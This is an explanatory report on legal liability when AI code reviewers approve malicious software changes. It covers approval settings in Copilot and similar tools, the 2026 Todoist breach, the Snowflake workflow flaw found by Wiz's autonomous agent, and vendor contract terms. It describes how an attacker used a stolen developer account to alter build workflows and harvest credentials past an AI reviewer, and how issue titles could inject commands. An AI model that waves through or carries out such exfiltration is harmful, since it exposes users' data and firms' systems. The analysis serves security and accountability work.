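# Who bears liability when an AI reviewer approves malicious software changes

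## How an AI reviewer comes to approve software changes, and who is involved

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the product, looking for mistakes, weak design and occasionally sabotage. Software firms increasingly give some of this work to AI reviewers, which use a language model to read proposed changes, comment on them and, if the firm allows it, approve them. An AI reviewer can approve a malicious change, one written to cause harm. The attacker is then liable for the damage, but attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. In practice, the loss falls on one or more of the companies that made, sold or relied on the reviewer, or on the people who used the software.

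### From pull request to release

An imaginary firm sells invoicing software. It keeps its code in a repository (a store of every file and every past version) on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many firms and volunteer projects develop software. To change how the software sends invoices, a developer edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes submitted for review. GitHub introduced the pull request in 2008. According to GitHub's own *Code review in the age of AI*, it combined a plain comparison of old and new text with a way for people to comment on the changes, approve them and merge them with a button.

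A reviewer can comment, ask for changes or approve. An approval is only an opinion unless the repository has a required approval rule, which blocks merging until a set number of reviewers have approved. If the invoicing firm sets that number at one, a single approval lifts the block.

Merging makes the change part of the main codebase. A developer usually does this with a click, though a firm can also have GitHub merge automatically once every condition is met. In the automated build that follows, scripts that GitHub calls workflows assemble, test and package the program. Workflows often hold credentials for other systems, so a malicious change to one can do damage before the firm has shipped anything. GitHub warned in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. That notice concerned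 code written by GitHub's own AI agent. By default, a human must approve before workflows run on that code, but since March 2026 repository administrators have been able to switch this check off.

Release puts the finished version into use. If the invoicing firm runs its software as an online service, it updates its own servers, and the malicious code can then reach any customer data on them. If customers install the software themselves, the malicious code runs on their machines.

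### Comment, assessment, approval

AI reviewers can have different levels of authority over software changes. The code reviewer in Copilot, GitHub's family of AI programming tools, offers three levels.

In the arrangement that gives the AI the least authority, it comments on particular lines of a change, and people read the comments and decide whether to approve it. This is still the default for Copilot. According to GitHub's instructions, Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count towards required approvals.

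Since 1 September 2026, every Copilot review has opened with an overview that includes a verdict on whether the pull request is ready to approve. The verdict does not count towards the merge rule either, but it may still influence a busy colleague who has forty files to read and sees at the top that Copilot found nothing wrong. A later dispute over who relied on what could easily depend on that influence.

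The third grant matters most for liability because it lets Copilot submit an approval that satisfies the required-approval rule, once administrators enable the feature. GitHub announced it on the same day, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's approval has the same effect as a teammate's.

The feature is off by default, and turning it on takes decisions at up to three levels. The administrators of an enterprise (the top-level account, which may contain many organisations) can forbid AI approvals or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn them on or off everywhere, enable them for chosen repositories, or let each repository decide. A repository's administrators can then turn them on or off and list the file paths that Copilot may approve. The invoicing firm, for instance, could let Copilot approve changes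 to its help pages and leave payment code to humans. If anyone adds new commits (further edits) after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human's, and the developer can ask Copilot for a new one.

These settings reflect deliberate choices by the deploying firm, which turned the feature on and decided how widely it applied. A claimant trying to show carelessness would start with those choices. The tool vendor's position is also awkward. GitHub sells the feature, but warns in the same documentation that Copilot is not guaranteed to spot every problem and advises customers to supplement its feedback with a human review. A firm that relies on Copilot's approval alone is therefore using the feature in a way GitHub advises against.

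Approvals launched in public preview, which GitHub uses to mean that customers can use them but the terms and behaviour may change, and GitHub's documentation still gives them that status. Later updates have mostly changed the review behind an approval. With GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), released on 11 September, Copilot began closing its own comments once a new commit had dealt with them, so it can now raise and close a concern without a second person being involved. An update of 6 November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), added fields that identify which reviews and comments came from Copilot, which matter if someone has to prove who approved what. On 17 November, in another notice headed *Copilot code review* (2026), GitHub previewed a setting that lets Copilot choose how thoroughly to examine each pull request, up to a limit the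 customer sets.

In *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, Pogorelec (2026) reported GitHub's own estimates of how many issues its AI review catches at three levels of effort. Lite, the cheapest, caught 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 a review. Balanced, the default, caught 61% for $1.18, and Max, designed for the final pass before a merge, caught 67% for $7.90. By these figures, even Max missed about a third of the issues. The figures also cover bugs in general, not sabotage, which may be harder to catch because attackers have a reason to hide it and AI reviewers can be deceived.

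### Who owns the merge button

In 2025, a year before it let Copilot approve any changes, GitHub published an article on code review subtitled "Why developers will always own the merge button". GitHub wrote that when part of the code comes from a model, the developer who hits "Merge" is accountable. It described the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it".

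The September 2026 feature is literally consistent with that promise, because approving and merging are separate acts and a developer can still be the one who merges. But it removes the assurance that a second person will look at the change. Where the rule requires one approval and Copilot supplies it, the author may be the only human who has looked at the change. This is tolerable if the author is an honest developer who has made a mistake, but if the author is an attacker using a developer's stolen account, no honest person has looked at the change and the attacker "owns" the merge.

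*Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for its competing GitHub repository check, now in public beta, lists ways a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. Claude's review can count as the one approval GitHub requires. A customer can also set the number of required human approvals to zero, which allows a bot-written change to merge without any human having seen it. Under one kind of rule, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because the rule does not itself start a review. Bot-written changes are no longer unusual, and in August GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent.

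GitHub's view of who is accountable does not settle liability, because an engineering article is not a contract and would not bind a court. But a court might well treat the article as evidence of what the software industry considered prudent in 2025.

### The parties

Apart from the attacker, three companies are most directly involved in the failure. The model provider supplies the AI model. The tool vendor sells a code-review product built on that model. The deploying firm is the software company, like the invoicing firm above, that lets the reviewer act on its own code.

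With Copilot, GitHub is the tool vendor and also runs the site that enforces the merge rule. The model provider is harder to identify. In the tests that Pogorelec described, GitHub combined a model from OpenAI with one from Anthropic, and the pair caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement at the same budget. Max now runs eight reviewers across three models, and a further reviewer checks and merges their findings. Customers cannot choose the models, and GitHub says Copilot may switch to another eligible one when its first choice is unavailable. The invoicing firm may therefore not know whose model approved a given change until it investigates. The error may also lie outside the models. LiteAI findings are put to a vote among four reviewers, so the product may not post a comment about a bug that only one of them reports. If a model catches the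 malicious line and the product then discards the warning, the tool vendor is the natural target for a claim.

One company can hold two of these roles. With Claude Approvals, Anthropic is both model provider and tool vendor. Todoist, which makes a popular to-do-list app, is both tool vendor and deploying firm, because it built its reviewer in-house. Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, described how this system, Doistbot, began in August 2025 as a script that passed changes to Google's Gemini. It grew to run about 4,500 reviews a month, at roughly a tenth of the cost of comparable products from the leading AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, reported that Todoist's AI reviewer passed an attacker's changes in November 2026. A firm that builds its own reviewer has no outside vendor to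 hold liable if the reviewer is badly designed. Todoist later adopted open models as well, which a firm can run without buying a service from whoever trained them, so it may not have a paid model supplier either.

The software's customers and users have no say in how changes to it are approved. Business customers have a contract with the deploying firm, but usually not with the tool vendor or the model provider. Individual users may have accepted an app's terms, or may only be people whose details a business customer entered into it.

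Open-source maintainers, who look after code that anyone may use for free, fit the scheme less neatly. They can be deployers, and GitHub (2025) named them among those who would benefit when it widened access to Copilot's reviews, but they also supply code to everyone else. If an AI reviewer passes a malicious change in a widely used open-source library, the harm can appear in the products of firms that have never used one, and the library's only maintainer may be a volunteer with no company or insurance.

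### Four kinds of loss

The law treats losses differently according to what someone has lost and who has lost it. Four kinds cover most of what a malicious change can do:

1. The deploying firm's own costs. It has to investigate, replace stolen credentials, rebuild its systems and perhaps close for several days, and some of its customers leave.
2. Business customers' losses. A wholesaler that cannot send invoices for a week loses income, pays staff to do the work by hand and may owe its own customers compensation.
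3. Leaked personal data, such as names, email addresses, passwords or bank details. The people concerned may suffer fraud or distress, or nothing they can measure.
4. Injury, or damage to individuals' property or data. Faulty software in a medical device can hurt a patient. A malicious update to a photo app can erase somebody's family pictures, which is a different wrong from leaking them.

A single attack can cause several of these. The first two consist mostly of pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for it outside a contract. A company hit by a malicious change may therefore struggle to recover its most likely losses, lost income and repair bills, from anyone it has no contract with.

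### How a loss moves from one party to another

Whoever suffers a loss bears it unless a rule shifts it to someone else. Most of these rules fall into a few categories.

Contract liability arises when a party breaks a promise it made in an agreement. If the invoicing firm promised the wholesaler that its service would be available 99.9% of the time, the wholesaler can claim for the lost week however carefully the firm reviewed its code. Normally, only the parties to the agreement can bring such claims against each other. The agreement can limit these claims, often with a liability cap, which is the most one side can recover from the other.

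A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. In a case about an AI reviewer, the parties would argue over particular decisions, such as whether a reasonable firm would have let an AI approval replace a human one for payment code, or whether a reasonable vendor would have sold that option with the warnings it gave.

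Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and product liability laws commonly limit claims to certain victims and kinds of harm. A photo-app user whose pictures were erased may therefore have a claim even if the wholesaler does not.

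A public authority imposes regulatory fines for breach of a legal duty, such as a duty to keep personal data secure, and the money goes to public funds rather than to the victims. A firm can be fined even if no customer sues it, and the fine is in addition to any compensation it owes.

Recourse is the right of a party that has compensated a victim to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party. The invoicing firm pays the wholesaler and then seeks recovery from the tool vendor, and the vendor, if it has to pay, seeks recovery from the model provider. Each claim needs its own legal basis. If the invoicing firm pays the wholesaler $2 million and the vendor's contract caps recovery at $100,000, the firm bears the other $1.9 million, even if the fault lay entirely in the vendor's product.

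## Two incidents of 2026 and what they show about fault

A claim based on fault needs facts about what failed and who could have prevented it. Two incidents in 2026 show how hard those facts can be to establish. In November, an attacker's changes passed Todoist's AI reviewer, and the attacker then stole account data from about 6% of Todoist's users. In June, the cloud data company Snowflake merged a change containing an ordinary vulnerability, and a security company later blamed GitHub's Copilot with little evidence.

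### The Todoist breach

The attack began on 22 November 2026 at 14:04 UTC, when the attacker first used a stolen credential for the system that holds Todoist's source code. The attacker altered workflow files in three repositories to collect more credentials, and could also read the source code. Todoist says nobody changed the app's code. Lazzaroni (2026) gives the fullest timeline in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs*.

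Sixteen hours later, at 06:06 on Monday, the attacker obtained a credential with administrator rights over Todoist's employee login system. The attacker changed one employee's sign-in settings, took over that person's work account and used it to enter the company's cloud infrastructure. Between 08:20 and 08:22 the attacker created new accounts there to keep access. From 09:08 the attacker could query databases and run commands on the servers that run the live service.

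In the main theft, the attacker downloaded a file of account records between 12:45 and 12:51. Todoist's monitoring flagged an unexpected administrator account at 17:01, about four hours after the download and almost 27 hours after the first use of the stolen credential. Staff then deleted the attacker's accounts and began revoking credentials.

The file covered about 6% of users, or roughly three million accounts by Faisal's estimate. It held email addresses, account creation dates and password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords. Todoist had hashed the passwords with SHA-1, an old method that leaves simple passwords open to automated guessing. Todoist said in its notice to users that it had found "no indication that the attacker signed in to those accounts", as quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026).

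Most of the three million may only have to change a password, but much smaller groups may have suffered more. The attacker took access tokens for Todoist or Slack from about 0.003% of users, which would be around 1,500 people if the app has 50 million users. For about 0.001%, the attacker searched tasks, comments and attachment names for passwords and keys to other services, including cryptocurrency wallets. According to Lazzaroni, a successful search could return up to 320 characters of text, so someone whose wallet key was in a task note could lose money. A similar share of users had connected Outlook to Todoist, and the attacker requested the subjects, senders and first 255 characters of their emails.

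The changes that passed review stole credentials, though the headline on Faisal's later article calls them "data-theft code". The attacker took the users' data by another route the next day, after taking over an employee's account and reaching production. A defendant could argue that some other safeguard should have stopped the attack at each of those later steps.

### Doistbot

Doistbot is the in-house code reviewer at Doist, the company that makes Todoist. Nineteen days before the attack, Prasad published an account of how the engineers had built it. They had a backlog because the number of pull requests was growing by double-digit percentages every month and people could not review them fast enough. Doistbot's reviews cost under $2 each on average, so the total bill at its monthly volume is below about $9,000 a month.

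Prasad presented Doistbot as a tool to "complement human code reviews", but also as critical to how Todoist builds and ships software. The first version was an experiment by the Android team, who described its job as a first pass. Its instructions contained the team's conventions, architecture and best practices. Two of its comments were about a duplicated function and a placeholder left where a workspace's name should go. Such comments are useful, but a reviewer that is good at spotting untidy code may still be poor at spotting theft, especially if nobody has asked it to look for it.

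The engineers rebuilt Doistbot several times. One rebuild made it easier to install but cut it off from the rest of the repository, so it received only the changed lines and reviewed them with stale or incomplete context. The engineers considered this a serious regression and looked for ways to restore access. Later versions used Pi, a coding agent, with models from several companies, and routed reviews between models to control costs.

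That routing complicates any claim against a model provider. Amir Salihefendić, Todoist's founder and chief executive, said he believed OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was one of the models in use, according to Faisal. A claimant would need Todoist's logs to find out which model read the attacker's changes.

### The chief executive's explanation

Salihefendić wrote in posts on X on 28 and 29 November, which Faisal reported, that the reviewer had treated the attacker's pull requests "like completely normal PRs", whereas a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He blamed the reviewer's instructions, saying the team "didn't have enough guardrails" telling it to look for data exfiltration (sending data out of a system without permission). Todoist added a check for exfiltration on 24 November at 21:27 Central European Time, the day after the alarm.

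In his posts on the second day, he said the reviewer was not the root flaw. The attackers had hacked a developer first, so the changes came from an account that Todoist trusted. The company's leading theory is that someone compromised an employee's device, but it has not confirmed this. He added that the improved reviewer now detects exfiltration attempts, but that models will not do so "out of the box".

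Much of this is against Todoist's interest, which makes it easier to believe. Its chief executive could have blamed OpenAI. Still, it is an early version of events from the company that would be the main defendant, and parts of it are hard to reconcile. A trusted account that made the changes look normal might have reassured a junior developer too, and it explains less if a junior developer would have caught the changes anyway.

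The added check somewhat supports the theory that the instructions were at fault, because Salihefendić says the reviewer now finds what it used to miss. But he did not report how the new version performs on the attacker's original changes, or how often it raises false alarms on legitimate ones. The false alarm rate matters because a reviewer that objected to every workflow change would also catch this attack, but would be useless in practice.

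### What nobody has established

The largest gap concerns the merge. Faisal reported that the AI reviewer passed the changes, but not whether Todoist's rules required its approval to merge them or whether a human also reviewed them. The case against Todoist would differ considerably depending on the answers.

If Doistbot's approval was enough and nobody else reviewed the changes, Todoist had made the same choice as a firm that switches on GitHub's approval feature. A claimant would say it had replaced a human check with an automated one that nobody had instructed to look for theft. If a human also approved the changes, two reviewers missed them, and the remark about the junior developer becomes hard to defend. If Doistbot only left comments and the rules let a developer merge without anyone's approval, the weak point was the rule, and a better AI reviewer would have helped only if somebody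 had read its warning in time.

The review may also have made no difference. Depending on a repository's settings, GitHub can run a workflow from a branch (a separate line of edits) before anyone merges it, if the account that uploaded it has write access. The attacker was using a developer's account. If the altered workflows ran as soon as the attacker uploaded them, the credentials could have been stolen before Doistbot finished its review, and its mistake would not have caused the loss. A claimant who sued over the AI review alone could then lose, however bad the review was.

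### Who controlled each safeguard

A claimant would therefore have reason to look beyond the reviewer. The table lists the main possible failures. Several could have happened together, and the evidence that Todoist was careless is stronger for some than for others.

| Possible failure | What happened at Todoist | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential security | The attacker used a stolen developer credential, possibly from a compromised device | Todoist and its employee |
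| Reviewer instructions | Doistbot had too little instruction to look for data theft | Todoist |
| Model | The models did not raise the alarm without being told to look | The model providers built the models; Todoist chose them |
| Merge rules | Nobody has said publicly which approvals the changes needed | Todoist set the rules; GitHub enforced them |
| Workflow permissions | Altered workflows gave the attacker further credentials | Todoist |
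| Monitoring | The alarm came about four hours after the download | Todoist |
| Old password records | Todoist still held SHA-1 hashes more than ten years after moving to newer methods | Todoist |

Todoist controlled most of these, partly because it built the reviewer itself. If the invoicing firm from the previous section had suffered the same attack while using a bought product, the vendor would have written at least the standard instructions and probably chosen the models. The vendor would then have had to explain why a product sold to review code did not look for stolen credentials by default.

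The case against the model provider is weaker but not hopeless. A claimant could argue that a leading model should notice a workflow giving away credentials, whatever its instructions say. The provider would reply that Todoist designed the review and that Todoist's chief executive blamed the instructions. His comment that models do not detect exfiltration "out of the box" helps both sides, because it suggests a limitation that providers could warn customers about and that a firm relying so heavily on AI review might have found by testing.

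Monitoring and old passwords have little to do with AI, but they may account for much of the damage. The attacker created new accounts more than four hours before downloading the file, so a prompt alarm then could have prevented the largest theft. *Todoist Confirms Data Breach* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen records belonged to people who had not changed their passwords since Todoist stopped using SHA-1. Long before it had an AI reviewer, the company decided to keep the old hashes so that these users could still log in. It now admits that it should have retired the method sooner.

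Todoist has since tightened its employee login system and the permissions it gives to workflows. Those repairs suggest where its engineers saw weaknesses, but after a breach a firm usually strengthens everything it can, including safeguards that were already reasonable. A later section covers what the breach means for claims under data protection law.

### The Snowflake flaw and the wrong culprit

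The Snowflake case involved no malicious change. A workflow in the public repository for the company's .NET connector, which lets programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform use Snowflake's databases, unsafely handled the titles of issues (public bug reports and feature requests). According to Wiz (2026), someone with no special access could open an issue with a specially written title and make the workflow run commands of their choosing.

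Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaw with Red Agent, an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities on its own. The agent used the flaw to get into Snowflake's internal Jira, where staff track their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw Advanced Security Missed* reported that Wiz was working within Snowflake's disclosure programme, under which outside researchers look for and report flaws. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed.

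The flaw was two months old when the public argument began. Snowflake merged the faulty change, pull request 1218, on 18 June 2026, and Wiz found the problem on 23 June. Wiz published its account on 17 August and corrected it at 19:57 UTC the same day.

According to the original account, Copilot introduced the flaw. GitHub disputed this and attributed the flaw to human error, as ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* reported. Wiz conceded in its correction that "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted", but still described Copilot as a co-author that had checked the change and found nothing wrong. Each company had a commercial interest in its version. Wiz sells security products, and its owner competes in AI with GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

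The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* found that Wiz's claim rested on a git trailer and was discredited within about eight hours. Git is software that records the history of a codebase. Each saved set of edits, or commit, has a message, and a trailer is a line in a standard format at the end of that message. One common trailer names a co-author. It is plain text that a person or a tool can add, and git does not check whether it is true.

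Even an accurate co-author trailer applies to the whole commit. If Copilot suggested one line of code and a developer wrote the other forty, the trailer doesn't show which line came from Copilot. Developers also often combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge, and the co-authors of each small commit can then appear as co-authors of the combined change. A trailer is equally weak evidence of review, because someone can help write part of a change without reading the rest.

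The tool's name caused further confusion. Copilot Autofix proposes repairs for problems that GitHub's security scanner has already found, but the OECD's AI-generated entry *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026) says Autofix "failed to detect" the flaw. A scan that raises no alert is also different from a reviewer reading a change and approving it, and a claimant who confused the two might sue over an approval that never happened.

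Better evidence would come from the repository's record of who approved and merged the change, the scanner's results, the individual commits before anyone combined them, and the AI tool's own logs. The firm and its vendors, who are the likely defendants, hold much of this evidence. Even without it, it is clear that Copilot could not have supplied an approval that Snowflake's rules required for pull request 1218 in June, because GitHub did not let Copilot's approval count towards a merge rule until September.

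## What the contracts between model provider, tool vendor and deploying firm say

A deploying firm that can prove its AI reviewer failed must usually bring its claim under a contract that the tool vendor wrote. In their published terms, the main suppliers promise little about the quality of a review and leave the customer to check it. Where those terms state a cap on liability, it is one year's fees.

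### Which contract applies

CodeRabbit sells an AI code-review product. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which covers enterprise customers, states that the product runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and disclaims responsibility for the accuracy, quality or security of anything a third party supplies. If the invoicing firm buys this product, its contract is with CodeRabbit, which has separate contracts with the model providers, so the firm has no contract claim against those providers.

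A firm that hosts CodeRabbit on its own systems has separate contracts with CodeRabbit and the model provider. Under CodeRabbit's *Self-Hosted Addendum*, the customer supplies its own account with a model provider, and CodeRabbit accepts no responsibility for how the model behaves. When a malicious change gets through, the firm has to find out whether the model missed the change or CodeRabbit's software lost the warning, and each supplier has a reason to blame the other.

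The contract for Copilot depends on who buys it, when, and from whom. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, companies that buy directly sign the GitHub Customer Agreement and a separate document for generative AI. Those that bought Copilot Business or Enterprise before 5 March 2026 have an older set of Copilot terms, and those that bought through Microsoft have their Microsoft agreement instead of GitHub's general terms. Individuals use GitHub's standard terms of service. GitHub offers Copilot approvals on both individual and business plans, so a volunteer maintainer and a bank can use the same feature but have quite different rights when it fails.

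Copilot's approval feature is also still in preview. Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, the licensing page for companies that buy through Microsoft, applies GitHub's preview terms to pre-release versions, whatever the customer's volume agreement says. The page also excludes previews from the "core" services for which Microsoft promises compliance with named audit standards. A company that negotiated good terms for Copilot may therefore find that they do not cover the feature that approved the malicious change.

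### What the suppliers promise and exclude

The table compares two model providers (Anthropic and OpenAI) with GitHub and CodeRabbit. The Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain rules for particular products. Its liability cap is in the main business agreement, which is summarised in *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Entries headed "earlier" come from OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a version OpenAI has since replaced, and show what a large provider was once willing to offer. The GitHub column covers only the standard terms, so a company with a GitHub or Microsoft business agreement has to look for its cap in that agreement.

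| | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub, standard terms | CodeRabbit, enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty on output | None; output comes "as is" | None for beta features. Earlier: the service would match its documentation, but no promise of accurate content | None; output comes "as-is" | None on output; for 30 days the service will match its documentation |
| Duty to check output | Customer decides whether output suits its use and where it needs human review | Customer supervises agents and reviews their actions. Earlier: human review "as appropriate" | User reviews, tests and validates all output before use | No separate duty; customer uses the service at its own risk |
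| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments for the previous 12 months | No figure; GitHub relies on exclusions | Payments for the previous 12 months |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data | Indirect, punitive and consequential losses | Lost profits, use, goodwill and data; indirect losses | Indirect and consequential losses, with exceptions |
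| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims over output; none for beta features | None; the user indemnifies GitHub | Intellectual property claims only |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Earlier: indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | No cap to lift | Indemnities, intentional misconduct, intellectual property violations |
| Law and forum | Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for European customers; otherwise Californian law and arbitration in San Francisco | Binding arbitration | Californian law, San Francisco courts | Californian law, San Francisco courts |

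CodeRabbit's warranty is the most generous of the current promises in the table, but it would rarely help. It lasts only 30 days from when the customer first gets access, so a firm attacked in its third month gets nothing under it. If the service falls short within those 30 days, CodeRabbit can either correct the problem or take the product back and refund fees for the period after the customer identified it. CodeRabbit also disclaims liability for "errors, omissions, or offensive material" in output, and failing to flag a malicious change is an omission.

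The excluded losses closely match those a malicious change is likely to cause. Anthropic excludes lost revenue, contracts, goodwill and data, so a firm whose customers leave after an attack cannot recover the income they would have brought. CodeRabbit does not name lost profits, so a customer could argue that some of them are direct losses. CodeRabbit also allows claims for indirect losses, up to its liability cap, when a party breaches confidentiality. But if malicious code steals data from the customer's own servers, it is hard to see how CodeRabbit breached confidentiality.

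### Indemnities in both directions

An indemnity could help a deploying firm more than a warranty, because suppliers usually don't cap their indemnities. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) seems to widen its protection. Since July 2025, GitHub has given business customers an indemnity that covers preview features and their output and isn't subject to the usual liability cap.

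GitHub elsewhere describes the Copilot indemnity as protection against intellectual property claims over Copilot's suggestions, and only for customers that have enabled a filter for duplicate code. The indemnity might therefore protect a customer if Copilot copied somebody's code into a suggestion. It probably wouldn't apply if Copilot approved code that stole the passwords of the customer's own clients, even though "third-party claims" sounds broad enough to include a claim by the wholesaler whose data the attacker stole.

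The customer's own indemnities could add to its liability. A business customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's "Inputs or other data". CodeRabbit has a similar indemnity for claims arising from customer data, which it defines to include source code. A malicious pull request is both an input and source code. If the wholesaler sued the vendor directly, the vendor could ask the invoicing firm to pay for the defence and any damages.

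These clauses make most sense when a customer uploads something it had no right to use, and a court might confine them to such cases, but their wording is broader. Anthropic's exceptions cover its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract and violations of law, but not ordinary carelessness. Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to indemnities, and CodeRabbit's cap limits only what CodeRabbit owes. The vendor may therefore owe at most a year's fees for a bad review while its customer faces unlimited liability for the same attack.

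CodeRabbit's terms also make the customer solely responsible for losses caused by someone else using the customer's CodeRabbit account, if the customer failed to keep the account details secure. CodeRabbit could rely on this term after an attack like the one on Todoist, which began with a stolen developer credential. The customer could reply that the stolen credential gave access to its code, not to its CodeRabbit account.

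### Reviewing a review

GitHub's standard terms make users responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". This is reasonable for code that Copilot has written, because a developer can read the code, run it and throw it away. It works poorly for an approval, because checking whether Copilot was right to approve a change means reading the change, which is the work the approval was meant to save. There may also be no time to check, since Copilot's approval counts as soon as Copilot submits it, and a firm that uses automatic merging may have the change in its main codebase moments later.

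GitHub's older Copilot terms also date from a time when the product mainly suggested code. Under the wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*, the customer keeps "all responsibility" for its code, including suggestions it accepts. An approval adds no code, but an attacker's change becomes part of the firm's code once the firm merges it, so GitHub could reasonably argue that the clause covers the change.

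The deploying firm would argue that a vendor that sells a substitute for a human reviewer cannot object that no human reviewed the change. If the clause required a person to check every approval, hardly anyone would have a reason to use the feature. A court should therefore read the clause as a duty to test the AI reviewer and set sensible limits on what it may approve.

The vendor would answer that the customer chose this arrangement and should bear the consequences. The customer had to switch approvals on, and it did not take the available precautions of keeping Copilot away from particular files or requiring two approvals, so that Copilot's alone would never be enough.

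Anthropic's wording fits that answer better than GitHub's. Under it, the customer evaluates whether output is suitable "including where human review is appropriate", so a customer may decide, at its own risk, that some output needs no human review. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, another vendor of AI coding tools, use almost the same words. Both companies also require customers to warn their own users to check factual statements in the output. These terms pass the duty to check to the deploying firm, which cannot sensibly pass it on to the wholesaler because the wholesaler never sees a pull request.

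OpenAI's terms come closest to having a clause on approvals. Under the section on OpenAI's own agents, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and is responsible for what they do. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". By that standard, a firm could let an agent approve a spelling correction without human review, but would struggle to defend doing the same for a change to a workflow that holds production credentials. The section may not cover every review product that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

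Between two businesses, the vendor probably has the stronger argument, because someone had to enable the feature and the warnings are clear. The firm's position would improve if the vendor had promised in its documentation that the tool would detect malicious code, or if a salesperson had said the firm didn't need human reviewers. However, CodeRabbit's contract includes a clause replacing all earlier understandings, which is meant to keep sales claims out of a later dispute.

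The duty to check can also hurt the firm in a claim by its own customers. The wholesaler's lawyers could show that the firm had accepted terms making it responsible for checking AI output, then let the AI approve changes to payment code without checking its approvals.

### A $30 million loss under a one-year cap

Suppose the invoicing firm buys 4,500 reviews a month, about as many as Prasad reported for Todoist's Doistbot, and pays a vendor $2 for each. Its yearly bill is 4,500 × 12 × $2, or $108,000. If a malicious change then causes a $30 million loss, a cap of one year's fees limits what the firm can recover from the vendor to $108,000, or 0.36% of the loss. The firm bears the other $29,892,000 unless it has insurance or can recover from someone else.

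The firm may not get even the $108,000. It first has to show that the vendor broke a promise or is otherwise liable, which is difficult when the vendor provides output "as is". Suppose the $30 million loss consists of $4 million for investigation and rebuilding, $11 million in lost subscriptions and $15 million in compensation to business customers. Anthropic's exclusions would remove the lost subscriptions, and any vendor would argue that the compensation is also an indirect loss. If that argument succeeds, $4 million remains, which the cap reduces to $108,000.

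A new customer can recover less because these caps depend on what it has already paid. If the attack came three months after the firm began buying reviews, its cap would be $27,000, or 0.09% of the loss.

The cap also falls with the price of the review. If a vendor charged GitHub's median costs and capped its liability at one year's fees, the firm could recover up to $10,260 with the cheapest review, at $0.19 each, and up to $426,600 with the most expensive, at $7.90 each. The firm that buys the weakest review is presumably the most likely to miss an attack, but it can recover the least if that happens.

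The model provider is even better protected. If the vendor pays the firm $108,000, it may try to recover that money from the provider. The cap on the provider's liability could be much higher than $108,000, because the vendor buys model access for all its customers, but the vendor has lost only what it paid the firm. Like the firm, the vendor bought output without a warranty, so the provider might pay nothing.

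Vendors have a serious argument for these caps. Suppose one customer in 200 suffers a $30 million loss each year through a failed review. Full compensation would cost an average of $150,000 per customer, more than the customer's entire bill, so no vendor could offer it for $2 a review. If the rate were one in 2,000, the average cost would be $15,000, and a vendor might reasonably include some cover in a higher price. The approval feature is three months old, so vendors and insurers have little experience to base an estimate of the rate on.

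### What deploying firms promise their customers

The deploying firm has usually promised its customers something about security. Suppliers of business software commonly promise to maintain a security programme, and the AI companies do so in their own contracts. CodeRabbit promises an "industry standard" programme. In its earlier terms, OpenAI promised multi-factor sign-in for employees, access rights no wider than necessary, and regular security reviews. If OpenAI broke those promises, the customer could also claim indirect losses, but the overall cap on liability still applied unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or worse.

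If the invoicing firm has made similar promises, the wholesaler can ask whether the firm kept its promise about access rights without knowing how an AI reviewer works. A workflow that gave an attacker access to production systems suggests that the firm did not.

Software companies often handle outages separately, through service credits, which are deductions from a later bill when a service is unavailable for too long. Under CodeRabbit's *Service Level and Support Agreement*, credits are the customer's only remedy for downtime. If the invoicing firm's contract had the same clause, the firm could compensate the wholesaler for a week without invoices by taking a small sum off its next bill. The wholesaler would try to argue that the incident was a breach of security, which the credits clause does not cover.

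Customers can get other concessions. Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) describes new terms for its project-tracking software, which apply to existing customers from 11 July. Under them, Linear defends customers against intellectual property claims, and the liability caps protect both sides. The copy is on a general hosting service rather than Linear's main site, so it is weaker evidence than the signed contract would be. Neither change would entitle a customer to compensation for stolen data.

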